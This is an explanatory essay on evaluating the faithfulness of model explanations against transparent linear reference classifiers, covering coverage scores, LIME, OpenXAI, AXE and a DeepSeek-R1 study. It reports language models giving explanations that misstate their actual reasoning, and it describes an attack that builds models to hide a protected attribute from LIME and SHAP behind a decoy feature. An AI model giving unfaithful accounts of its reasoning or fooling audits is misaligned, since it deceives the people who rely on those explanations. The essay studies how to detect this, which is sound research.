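# Evaluating explanations against a transparent reference classifier: choosing the baseline and testing whether results depend on it

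## What a transparent reference classifier is and what it can show

Text classification is the task of giving a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Large language models can do this on request and can also give a reason for the label. For example, a model may label a review "positive" and give as its reason that the reviewer admired the plot. That may be true of the review, but it doesn't show whether the word "plot", or any other part of the review, affected the label. The model could have given the same reason even if the label was based on something else, perhaps the film's reputation in its training data.

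One way to check such a reason is to use a much simpler model. A researcher takes a classifier whose arithmetic anyone can follow, usually logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, finds which words in the review push its score towards each label, and counts how many of those words the explanation mentions. The simple model is the reference classifier, a transparent model whose weights are used as evidence for judging the explanation. The explained model is the one whose prediction the explanation is about. How much a match or a mismatch means depends on how the two models are related, and in some studies they are the same model.

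### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its prediction. Earlier work often conflated the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. For example, if a text generator is trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier, its output will sound human but may not describe the classifier accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and assumes that the model used that reason. In that setting, a persuasive explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome.

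Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't measure whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the system decided. They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness directly, because anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

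So there is no known true reason to check an explanation against. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way around this. It uses a separate attribution method, which gives every input word a share of the prediction, to estimate the most influential word in each input, and treats that word as a stand-in for the true reason.

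Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead test explanations against behaviour, on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of, for example, patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Five other models then guessed the first model's answer on a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The explanations raised the guessers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, though, the explanation led all five guessers to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose active measures when the sexes were swapped. Language models'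 explanations therefore carry some information about their behaviour, but an individual explanation can still be badly misleading.

Many older tests delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the prediction changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that such tests suit language models poorly. The same prompt can give different outputs on different runs, and a missing comma can change a label. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after the test deletes every word that expresses one.

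Comparing an explanation with a separate reference classifier does not require editing the text or rerunning the model being explained. It needs the text, the label, the explanation and a simple model that takes little compute to train. The method also has a drawback, which is easier to understand after seeing how the simple model works.

### How a linear classifier scores a text

A linear classifier works on numbers, so the first step turns each text into a list of them, with one entry per vocabulary word. The usual choice is TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. Term frequency is how often the word occurs in the text. Inverse document frequency is a multiplier that grows as the word becomes rarer across the whole collection. In scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, part of a widely used Python library, the default multiplier is

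idf(t) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1

where n is the number of texts and df(t) the number of texts that contain the word t. The library's documentation works this out for a collection of four short sentences. A word that occurs in all four gets a multiplier of 1.00, a word in three of them 1.22, in two 1.51, and in only one 1.92. Common words thus count for less, though they never drop to zero. By default the software also rescales each text's list so that the squares of its entries sum to 1, which keeps long reviews from having larger numbers just for being long.

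With single words as features, this representation discards word order, so "Great plot, dull ending" and "dull plot, great ending" become the same list of numbers.

The classifier has one weight, or coefficient, for every word. To score a text it multiplies each word's value by that word's coefficient, adds the products, and adds a constant called the bias:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Logistic regression then converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps large negative scores to nearly 0, a score of zero to 0.5 and large positive scores to nearly 1. A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes the same kind of score but assigns one class if the score is above zero and the other if it is below.

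The two methods differ in how they find the coefficients. Each starts from texts that people have labelled and looks for the weights that make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. With the true label y written as +1 or −1, the losses for one text are

logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−ys))

hinge loss (the SVM's) = max(0, 1 − ys)

The product ys is positive when the score is on the correct side of zero, and it grows as the score moves further in that direction.

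| ys | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 3 |

The hinge loss is exactly zero for any text on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of 1 or more, so small changes in the weights do not reduce the loss on that text. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so every text has some influence on the weights. An SVM's coefficients therefore depend on the texts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, while those of logistic regression depend on all the texts, and most on the hard cases. In practice, both methods usually also penalize large weights, so that a word seen in two or three texts does not get a very large coefficient.

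Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, show that a single training step changes a logistic regression weight in proportion to the classifier's error on the text multiplied by the feature's value in that text. A review without the word "dull" therefore does not change the coefficient of "dull". In their example, all weights start at zero, and the first training text is a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. After one step, the weight for negative words is +0.1, which has the wrong sign, and only further reviews can correct it. Because the error is computed from the whole score, a word's final coefficient also depends on which other words the classifier can use.

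### Coefficient and contribution

People call these models transparent because each word adds one term to the score, independently of the others, and the terms plus the bias give the score exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. They cite attention mechanisms in neural networks, which researchers considered interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on this. For a linear classifier, adding up the terms verifies how the model computed its score, but it doesn't explain why a word got its coefficient.

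A reader might take two quantities from such a model, a word's coefficient and its contribution. The coefficient is the same in every text. The contribution is the coefficient times the word's value in one text, which is the amount the word adds to that text's score.

Weights and contributions can rank features quite differently, and explaining the score of a particular review requires the contributions. Jurafsky and Martin score a short film review on six features with given weights. The presence of an exclamation mark has the third-largest weight, 2.0, but contributes nothing because the review has no exclamation mark. The logarithm of the review's length has a weight of only 0.7, but its value is 4.19, so it contributes +2.93, more than any feature except the counts of positive and negative words.

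There is also a formal argument for the contribution. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examine three conditions that theorists often impose on attribution methods:

- The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its output on some baseline input.
- A feature that never affects the output must get zero.
- The attributions for a sum of models must be the sum of the attributions for each.

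For a linear model, these conditions allow only one attribution, and deriving it takes little more than arithmetic. The third condition lets us split the model into single-word pieces, the second gives each piece's credit to its own word alone, and the first fixes the amount at wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), where x′ⱼ is the word's value in the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau then drop the first two conditions as too restrictive for models in general.

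If the baseline is an empty text, every x′ⱼ is zero and the formula gives the contribution as defined above. A different baseline gives different contributions, and a weak word's contribution can change sign, as the next example shows.

### One review worked through

As an example, a linear classifier trained to recognise positive reviews scores the review "great plot, dull ending". The numbers below are invented and rounded, and the bias is zero.

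| Word | Coefficient | TF-IDF value | Contribution to "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | +2.0 | 0.5 | +1.00 |
| plot | +0.1 | 0.4 | +0.04 |
| dull | −1.5 | 0.6 | −0.90 |
| ending | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 |

The contributions sum to +0.06, so the classifier narrowly labels the review positive. If it is a logistic regression, the predicted probability of a positive review is 0.515. The words with the largest contributions, in order, are "great", "dull", "ending" and "plot", and the first two account for nearly all of the total magnitude.

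A word is a supporting feature for a label if its contribution raises that label's score, and a contradicting feature if its contribution lowers it. For "positive", the supporting features are "great" and "plot" and the contradicting ones are "dull" and "ending". For "negative", the two sets swap, so the split is meaningful only once the researcher has stated which label it refers to. With more than two classes, each class has its own set of coefficients, and one feature can support several classes. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with three sentiment labels, an exclamation mark has weights of 3.5 for positive, 3.1 for negative and −5.3 for neutral.

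If the baseline were an average film review in which "plot" has a value of 0.5, the word's share would be 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.01, and it would move from the supporting set to the contradicting one. "Great" and "dull" would stay in their current sets under any reasonable baseline.

Now suppose a model has labelled the review positive and explained: "The reviewer thought the film was great, if a little dull." Coverage is the share of a set of reference features that the explanation mentions:

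coverage = (features in the set that the explanation mentions) / (features in the set)

The explanation contains "great" but not "plot", so its supporting coverage is 1/2. It contains "dull" but not "ending", so its contradicting coverage is also 1/2.

These numbers are crude. Leaving out "plot" halves the explanation's supporting coverage, although "plot" supplies only 0.04 of the 1.04 points on the positive side. If the researcher had kept only the strongest feature on each side, both figures would be 1. The formula also doesn't measure how the explanation uses a word. "Dull" appears here as a concession, which is sensible for a mixed review, but coverage would be the same if it appeared as praise. A paraphrase such as "the reviewer loved it" scores zero if the matching looks only for the same words. An explanation that quotes the entire review gets full coverage on both sides, so a high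 supporting figure means little without the contradicting figure.

### Internal and external references

Suppose first that the classifier in the table is the model that labelled the review. It is then an internal reference, meaning that explanations of the model are checked against the model's own contributions. An explanation that gives "plot" as the main reason for the positive label is wrong, because "great" contributed 25 times as much. This check doesn't depend on whether "plot" is a good reason for liking a film, or whether the review is positive. Researchers have used this arrangement to test automatic explanation methods, including LIME, which explains single predictions.

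An internal reference can show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning whether it named the words that moved this model's score on this text. A small mismatch can come from choices that remain open, such as the baseline and the number of words to keep, but a large one is an error in the explanation. The explained model has to be simple enough to read, which limits the test because a model that simple hardly needs explaining. Passing the test shows that a method works on linear classifiers, but leaves open whether it works on a neural network.

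Suppose a large language model labels the review, and we train the linear classifier separately on other labelled reviews. The classifier is then an external reference. Its coefficients describe the data, as far as a model that receives only weighted word counts can capture it, and not the language model. If the language model labels the review negative and explains that the ending let the film down, its explanation cites the weaker of the two negative words, since the table gives "ending" 0.08 and "dull" 0.90. Yet the language model may have given most weight to how the film ends, as many filmgoers would. In that case, the mismatch accurately shows that the two models solve the same task in different ways.

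Sarcasm provides a clearer example. If a review opens with "A great way to waste two hours" and the language model labels it negative because it treats "great" as ironic, a faithful explanation would cite that word. But for a classifier with the coefficients above, "great" is the strongest evidence against the negative label, so the explanation would be marked as citing a contradicting feature.

Two models can agree on every label while using different evidence. This contradicts what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They list it among the premises behind existing faithfulness tests without endorsing it. Suppose every positive review in a collection contains both "great" and "10/10" and no negative review contains either. One classifier could rely entirely on the word and another entirely on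 the rating. They would agree on every review, but a perfectly faithful explanation of either would fail if tested against the other. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that this also happens outside toy cases, where models of comparable accuracy give substantially different explanations for their decisions.

A match with an external reference does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. A language model could recognise the film, ignore the review, and still mention "great", because it is an obvious word to use when explaining a positive label.

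An external reference can support a claim about the explanation and the data, namely that the explanation mentions words that go with the label in texts of this kind. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025), which compares explanations by the language model DeepSeek-R1 with linear classifiers, likewise describes its result as alignment with an external lexical baseline rather than faithfulness. Such alignment is still worth measuring. If explanations across thousands of texts mentioned predictive words no more often than other words in the same texts, there would be good reason to doubt that the explanations had much to do with the wording of those texts.

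Jacovi and Goldberg want human labels kept out of faithfulness tests, because a test should treat explanations of right and wrong predictions alike, and human labels introduce ideas of what the model should have done. But an external reference usually learns its coefficients from such labels. Suppose the explained model wrongly classifies a review as positive because it treats the word "ending" as a sign of praise. A faithful explanation will cite "ending", but the reference, trained on correct labels, has a negative coefficient for that word. The explanation therefore scores lower for accurately describing the model's mistake.

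## When the reference is the model being explained: LIME's gold features, OpenXAI and the dispute over coefficients

The model being explained can serve as the reference only if it is simple enough to read, and most models that people want explained are not. Researchers therefore train a simple model, run an explanation method on it as if it were opaque, and compare the result with the model's weights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the explanation method LIME and tested it this way.

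### LIME's gold-feature test

LIME needs only the inputs and outputs of the model it explains. For a text, it makes many copies with some words missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The user sets K, the maximum number of words in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per text and K = 10.

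They used two collections of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, and trained on 1,600 reviews from each. They explained two kinds of model: a sparse logistic regression, in which most coefficients are exactly zero, and a decision tree, which reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no questions about words. Neither model could use more than ten features for any review. The words a model used for a review are its gold features, which the researchers could read directly from the model. They scored each explanation by recall, the fraction of gold features it contained, and averaged the scores over the 400 test reviews. This is coverage as defined above, with supporting and contradicting features pooled.

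The LIME paper compares LIME with three other methods. The parzen method estimates how steeply the model's output changes with each feature and keeps the ten with the steepest slopes. A greedy method removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction changes or it has removed ten words. The third method picks ten words at random.

LIME's recall was above 90 percent for both models on both collections. Parzen's recall was low overall, which Ribeiro and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many features. The greedy method roughly matched parzen on logistic regression but was much worse on decision trees, where changing one word often has no effect. For example, suppose a tree labels a review positive if it contains "great", and checks for "excellent" only if "great" is missing. If a review contains both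 words, the tree uses only "great", so "great" is the gold feature. A method that deletes one word at a time misses it, because without "great" the tree finds "excellent" and still labels the review positive.

A recall above 90 percent is less impressive given how few gold features there were. Maas (2020), in *How do you explain that?*, a student report from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reran the experiment with the published code. The limit of ten gold features was a maximum, and keeping every review within it required a logistic regression so sparse that the average review had only two or three. For the decision tree the average was about 1.5. If a review had two gold features, a ten-word explanation could include eight words that didn't matter and still have perfect recall, because recall doesn't penalise extra words. Precision does, but it could not exceed 0.2 in that case.

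Random guessing would still have scored poorly on this test, since ten words picked at random from a review with 60 different words would contain a sixth of the gold features on average. But the test couldn't separate good methods from very good ones. In Maas's rerun, SHAP, a competing method that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, found every gold feature of the logistic regression, while LIME did best on the trees. Maas then let the logistic regression use more features, until the average review had 9.5 gold features for books and 9.8 for DVDs, close to the ten words an explanation could contain, and recall fell.

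### How OpenXAI scores an explanation

Recall treats a word that decided the label the same as one that barely affected it. Later benchmarks also compare the sizes and signs of the attributions, so their designers had to decide which numbers from the linear model counted as the truth. OpenXAI (Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) uses the coefficients of a logistic regression. Its data are tables with one column per feature, such as tables of loan applicants. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists the measures OpenXAI uses to compare an explanation with the coefficients.

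Suppose a credit model has coefficients of +1.8 for income, −1.2 for debt, +0.4 for age and +0.1 for years in current job. An explanation gives income +0.9, debt −0.3, age −0.5 and years in job +0.1. Features are ranked by absolute size, so the explanation puts age above debt. The scores below use the top three features (n = 3).

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top n features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
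| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two full rankings | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 5/6 |

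The same explanation scores anywhere from 1/3 to 1. When Rawal and colleagues applied these measures to seven explanation methods on four datasets, the methods that scored best differed substantially from one measure to another.

### Coefficients or contributions

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, objects to using the coefficients as the reference. A linear model has one coefficient vector, so OpenXAI compares every applicant's explanation with the same coefficients. Akhavan Rahnama considers these a global explanation, which describes the model as a whole. LIME and SHAP produce local explanations, which concern one prediction and should be able to differ from case to case.

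He prefers a reference that he and three colleagues had proposed earlier, the model-intrinsic additive score. For logistic regression this is the contribution, wⱼxⱼ, on the scale of the log-odds. If p is the probability of a class, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Putting the sigmoid function into the formula gives back the classifier's score:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

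Each feature thus adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the other features are.

Take a model with w = (2, −1), no bias, and a case with x = (0.1, 3).

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | −1 |
| Value | 0.1 | 3 |
| Contribution | +0.2 | −3 |

Feature 1 is twice as important as feature 2 when importance is measured by coefficient, but feature 2 is 15 times as important as feature 1 when it is measured by contribution. Feature 2 is why the score is −2.8 and the probability only 0.057. An explanation of (0.2, −3) reproduces the model's arithmetic exactly, yet it would score zero on OpenXAI's feature agreement for the single top feature.

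The same case shows why the log-odds scale matters. Feature 1 adds 0.2 to the log-odds whether feature 2 is zero or at its actual value of 3, but its effect on the probability changes. If feature 2 were zero, feature 1 would raise the probability from 0.500 to 0.550. At feature 2's actual value, feature 1 raises it only from 0.047 to 0.057.

A feature's contribution and its coefficient can also differ in sign, because many tables contain negative values, for example after an analyst has subtracted the average from each column. If feature 1 were −0.1, its contribution would be −0.2 while its coefficient stayed at +2. A correct statement that this feature lowered the score would then count as a sign error.

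I think Akhavan Rahnama is right about attributions, but coefficients are the correct reference when the question is how much the score would change if a feature rose by one unit. For a linear model, that change is the same for every case. Some explanation methods measure this change. On a linear model, the gradient of the score, meaning its slope in each feature, returns the coefficients, and a common variant that multiplies the gradient by the input returns the contributions. By construction, the plain gradient therefore matches the coefficients perfectly, and the variant matches the contributions. Ranking the two against either reference shows which quantity each method computes, but very little about which method is better.

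LIME's weights can reflect either a model's coefficients or its features' contributions. Garreau and Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that when the explained function is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to its gradient, although poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. On text, however, LIME varies whether a word is present, so the slope it estimates is the change in score when the word goes from absent to present. That change is the word's contribution if deleting the word doesn't affect the values of the others. The rescaling step in TF-IDF breaks this condition slightly, because deleting a word increases the values of those that remain.

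### What zero means

Contributions depend on the baseline, and w·x sets the baseline to zero. For word counts, that is an empty text, but in other data zero can be arbitrary. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to its score for every degree Celsius. At 20 °C, temperature contributes 2.0. If we rewrite the same model in Fahrenheit, the coefficient becomes 0.056, the value becomes 68 and the bias falls by 1.8. Every prediction stays the same, but temperature now contributes 3.8.

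Shifting a feature's zero point doesn't change its coefficient, but changing its unit does. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides the coefficient by 100 and leaves the contribution unchanged. The contribution measured from the average, w(x − x̄), depends on neither the zero point nor the unit. In the case above, suppose the averages are 0.5 for feature 1 and 3.2 for feature 2. The contributions become 2 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.8 and −1 × (3 − 3.2) = +0.2. Feature 1 is again the more important one, and both signs have flipped.

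Akhavan Rahnama objects to replacing features with their averages when measuring importance, because a feature that happens to have an average value then gets an importance of zero even if the model relies on it heavily. But w·x also gives zero for any feature whose value is zero, however large its weight. Neither result is a mistake. Debt doesn't explain why an applicant with average debt scores differently from the average applicant, and "dull" doesn't explain why a review without that word scores differently from an empty text. A researcher who uses contributions has to choose and state the comparison, and the explanation method should use the same one.

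The zero point also matters for models that are readable but not linear. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used feature-additive models as their reference, according to the online catalogue of evaluation methods at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The score in such a model is a sum of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and each function may be a curve. A linear model is the special case in which every function is a straight line through zero. A feature's contribution can still be read as fⱼ(xⱼ), and the curves make the test harder than one with a linear model. However, adding 5 to one function and subtracting 5 from another changes the contributions but leaves the model's scores unchanged, so the researcher has to fix a baseline.

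### How the similarity measure can pick the winner

Even when the reference is settled, the result can depend on how we measure an explanation's closeness to it. Suppose the true contributions of three features are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and two methods give explanations A and B.

| | A: (0.45, 0.46, 0.10) | B: (0.90, 0.05, 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.993 | 0.811 |
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.53 |
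| Spearman rank correlation | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as vectors, so it depends on their proportions and not on their overall size. By that measure A is nearly perfect. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the numbers. A swaps the top two features, so it scores 0.5, while B has all three in order and scores 1.

I would rather have A. It correctly shows two features of similar importance and a minor one. B gives the top feature 91 percent of the total when its true share is 50 percent, so anyone who read it would conclude they could ignore the second feature. But if the explanation names just one feature ("declined because of debt"), only the top-ranked feature matters, and B gets that right.

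Akhavan Rahnama suggests rank-based measures for tabular data, where people usually see features sorted by importance, and thinks cosine similarity may suit text and images better, but he leaves the best choice open. Rank correlation over all the words is a poor fit for long texts such as reviews, because a few words contribute substantially and dozens contribute almost nothing, so the correlation mostly measures the order of words that hardly matter. Comparing only the top few features, as OpenXAI does, avoids this, but the result may then depend on the cut-off. Maas used normalized discounted cumulative gain, a measure from search engine research that counts the whole list but gives the top positions more weight.

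### Evaluation without a ground truth

Rawal and colleagues want to drop this kind of comparison. They repeat the objection that one coefficient vector can't serve every case, and they add another. If a model has coefficients (0.7, 0.3), every explanation with two positive numbers, the first larger than the second, gets the same score on OpenXAI's agreement measures. The scores also stay the same if the model's coefficients are instead (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) or (0.02, 0.01). The first feature has 99 times the weight of the second in one of these models and almost the same weight in another, so Rawal and colleagues call it absurd that an explanation's score doesn't change.

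This second objection seems to me to be more about the measures than the reference. The agreement measures ignore size, but cosine similarity can detect differences in it. For example, an explanation of (0.99, 0.01) has a cosine similarity of 1.00 with a model that has those coefficients and 0.72 with a model with coefficients (0.99, 0.98). Switching from coefficients to contributions would address the first objection, and using a measure that keeps size would address much of the second. Both changes would preserve the comparison with a known truth.

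They also criticise the main alternative, which changes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction moves. Their example has four clusters of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that predicts 1 whenever the first feature is above zero and ignores the second. For the point (2, 2), a good measure should give a higher score to an explanation that names the first feature than to one that names the second. But if the test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the first feature, its value drops below zero only about three times in 100,000, so both explanations score practically zero. Wider noise changes the prediction more often but creates points unlike any in the data. Moreover, LIME finds the weights that best fit the model's outputs on altered inputs, so a test that scores explanations by how well they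 fit such outputs will favour LIME and similar methods almost by definition.

Their replacement, AXE, changes no inputs and needs no true explanation. It takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest for a case and finds the k cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone. It then uses the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess the model's prediction for the case. The score is the share of correct guesses over the dataset. In the cluster example, neighbours on the first feature all have the same prediction, so the explanation that names it scores about 1.0. Neighbours on the second feature have mixed predictions, so the explanation that names it scores about 0.5.

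The strongest results for AXE come from models built to deceive. Rawal and colleagues used an existing attack in which a model decides by a protected attribute such as race or sex, but is built so that LIME or SHAP reports a harmless feature instead. Across ten such models for credit and criminal justice data, AXE always scored explanations that named the protected attribute higher than those that named the decoy. On one credit model, the average scores were 1.00 and 0.68. The test that changes the input features ranked important failed on three of the ten models, and the test that changes those ranked unimportant failed on seven.

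AXE measures whether the named features predict the model's output, and a feature can do that without the model using it. Suppose we keep only two of the four clusters, those at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The two features now rise and fall together, so a point's neighbours on the second feature also share its prediction. AXE would give about 1.0 to an explanation that names the second feature, even though the model ignores it. Comparing the explanation with an internal reference would reveal the error, because that feature's coefficient is zero. In text, where "great" and "10/10" often appear in the same reviews, this would happen often. AXE also uses only the absolute sizes of the attributions, and only to pick the top n. Reversing every sign therefore leaves the score unchanged, and (0.7, 0.3) and (0.99, 0.01) get the same score, as they do in OpenXAI.

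So I don't think AXE replaces the comparison with a readable model. It's useful for models nobody can read, where explanations can't be compared with the weights.

### The blame problem

The best argument for internal references is what Akhavan Rahnama calls the blame problem. When an explanation does badly in a test, either the explanation method or the explained model may be at fault, and most tests don't show which. *Unifying VXAI*, a survey of evaluation methods by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), describes the same difficulty for a person looking at a heatmap that marks the parts of a picture behind the label "bird". A strange heatmap may mean that the method failed, or that the model relies on the wrong part of the picture. A sensible heatmap may also be misleading, if the model is flawed and the explanation happens to be unfaithful to it.

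Akhavan Rahnama finds versions of this problem in four common kinds of test.

- Deletion tests remove the features that an explanation ranks highest. In his example a neural network labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, and LIME marks the bird's body. After the test removes the body, the network still predicts a bird, and LIME gets the blame, although the network may simply be responding badly to a damaged picture.
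- Tests on artificial data let the researcher decide in advance which features determine the label. But the trained model may have found another way to the right answer, and then a faithful explanation will differ from the researcher's list.
- Randomization tests scramble a network's weights and expect the explanations to change. Networks can learn useful patterns even from random labels, so he doubts that scrambling always destroys what the model knows.
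- Tests with people ask them to predict the model's output from the explanation. They may fail because they know little about the subject, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

I find the bird example less convincing than the artificial data. If the network still predicts "bird" without the body, the background may have been enough for the prediction, and an explanation that marked only the body would then be incomplete. His conclusion still holds, because the test can't distinguish this case from one in which the hole left in the picture distorts the prediction.

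An internal reference takes the true contributions from the explained model itself, on the original input, so it doesn't matter whether the model is accurate or biased. For example, a method that correctly reports that a classifier mistakenly treats "ending" as praise will score well, although it would score lower against an external reference.

A low score can still come from the design of the test, though not from uncertainty about the model. The researcher may have compared a gradient with contributions, used mismatched baselines, or chosen a similarity measure that penalizes a swap between two nearly equal features. The researcher can change each of these choices to see whether the score recovers. Even a true contribution describes only the model, and it can be a poor guide to the data when there are suppressor variables, which get a weight because they cancel noise in another feature.

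### From a linear model to a complex one

Akhavan Rahnama accepts that an explanation method that succeeds on a logistic regression may not succeed on a neural network, and adds that each type of transparent model needs its own definition of ground truth.

The gap is especially wide for LIME because it approximates the explained model with a linear one. If the explained model is already linear, the approximation can be almost exact, so the test checks little more than whether LIME samples enough copies and picks the right words. Most of the possible errors come from interactions between features. Suppose a model adds 1 to its score when a review contains both "surprisingly" and "good", and nothing when it contains only one of them. Deleting either word lowers the score by 1, so a method that deletes single words credits each with 1, for a total of 2, although the two together added only 1.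 A test on a linear model can't reveal this error because linear models have no interactions. A decision tree does contain them, so the tree half of LIME's gold-feature test is more informative, although with 1.5 gold features per review there can't have been many interactions to find.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on less readable models, using a different experiment. They marked a random quarter of all features as untrustworthy and removed them from each review. If the model's prediction changed, it counted as untrustworthy. A simulated user then had to reach the same verdict from the explanation alone, by discounting any marked words in it. The table gives the F1 score on the book reviews, which combines precision and recall for the trustworthy predictions.

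| Method | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Greedy | 53.7 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 53.3 |
| Parzen | 84.0 | 87.6 | 94.3 | 92.3 |
| LIME | 96.6 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 96.7 |

The random forest combined 1,000 decision trees and received averaged word vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, instead of word counts. LIME did as well on it as on logistic regression, which is some evidence that its success carries over. But predictions are labeled trustworthy or not by removing words, which is also how LIME learns its weights, so LIME has the advantage that Rawal and colleagues describe. The experiment also doesn't check whether LIME found the features that the forest used, because nobody had a list of them. Parzen, for example, had low recall of gold features but still scored 94.3 on the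 forest.

LIME found over 90 percent of the gold features in a sparse logistic regression, but Rawal and colleagues' experiments show that it can rank the wrong feature as most important when someone designs the model to fool it. Such deceptive models are weak evidence of how often LIME fails on ordinary ones. They do show that we can't infer from LIME's success on a linear model that it works on models in general.

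One could narrow the gap by making the reference more complicated while keeping it readable. The survey by Dembinsky and colleagues, which sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, includes comparison with a readable model as an established approach. Its entry in DFKI's online version of the survey calls this a white-box check and lists twelve studies, starting with LIME's. Some of them use small nonlinear neural networks whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they know how the networks work. If the readable model uses only a few features, the entry recommends accuracy, precision or recall, as in the gold-feature test. Otherwise, it recommends a similarity measure or an error measure such as the mean squared difference.

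Researchers developed white-box checks for methods that give each feature a number. DFKI's entry suggests that the checks could extend to explanations in ordinary language, since a person can read such an explanation and see whether it fits the model's known reasoning, but it describes automating this as difficult. There is another obstacle when a large language model explains its own label. Even when its weights are available, nobody can read contributions from them as they can from a logistic regression, so a linear classifier used to check its explanation has to be an external reference.

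## Comparing DeepSeek-R1's explanations with logistic regression

Patil asked whether DeepSeek-R1's explanations mention the words that predict the label in a separately trained logistic regression, and whether this changes when DeepSeek-R1 gets the label wrong. He published the study as a preprint in October 2025 and later revised it under the title *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*.

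### From a text to a coverage score

The revised study uses three datasets. IMDB supplies 25,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. AG News supplies 7,458 short news items in four classes, including Business and Sci/Tech. WikiOntology supplies 70,000 entries, sorted by the kind of thing they describe.

DeepSeek-R1 produces a label and an explanation from a single prompt. The logistic regression uses TF-IDF values for single words (unigrams) and pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams). The pairs capture a little of the word order, so "not good" can have a negative coefficient even though "good" has a positive one. But pairs are harder to find in an explanation. If a review contains "not good" and DeepSeek-R1 writes that the film "was not very good", the explanation contains both words but not the pair.

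For each text, Patil takes the k features that most influence the logistic regression and divides them into supporting and contradicting features. He used k = 5 in the first version of the preprint and added 3 and 7 in the revision. He then checks which of these features the explanation mentions. Exact matching requires the feature as written, while token matching compares individual words. Each explanation gets one score for supporting coverage and one for contradicting coverage.

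Patil averages the scores separately for correct and incorrect predictions and subtracts:

Δsupport = mean supporting coverage when correct − mean supporting coverage when incorrect

Δcontra = mean contradicting coverage when correct − mean contradicting coverage when incorrect

Δ* = Δsupport − Δcontra

Δ* is the support–contra asymmetry. It is positive if explanations of correct predictions lean more towards supporting features than explanations of incorrect ones do. Here is an example with invented averages:

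| | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting coverage | 0.60 | 0.45 | Δsupport = +0.15 |
| Contradicting coverage | 0.20 | 0.30 | Δcontra = −0.10 |

Here Δ* = 0.15 − (−0.10) = 0.25.

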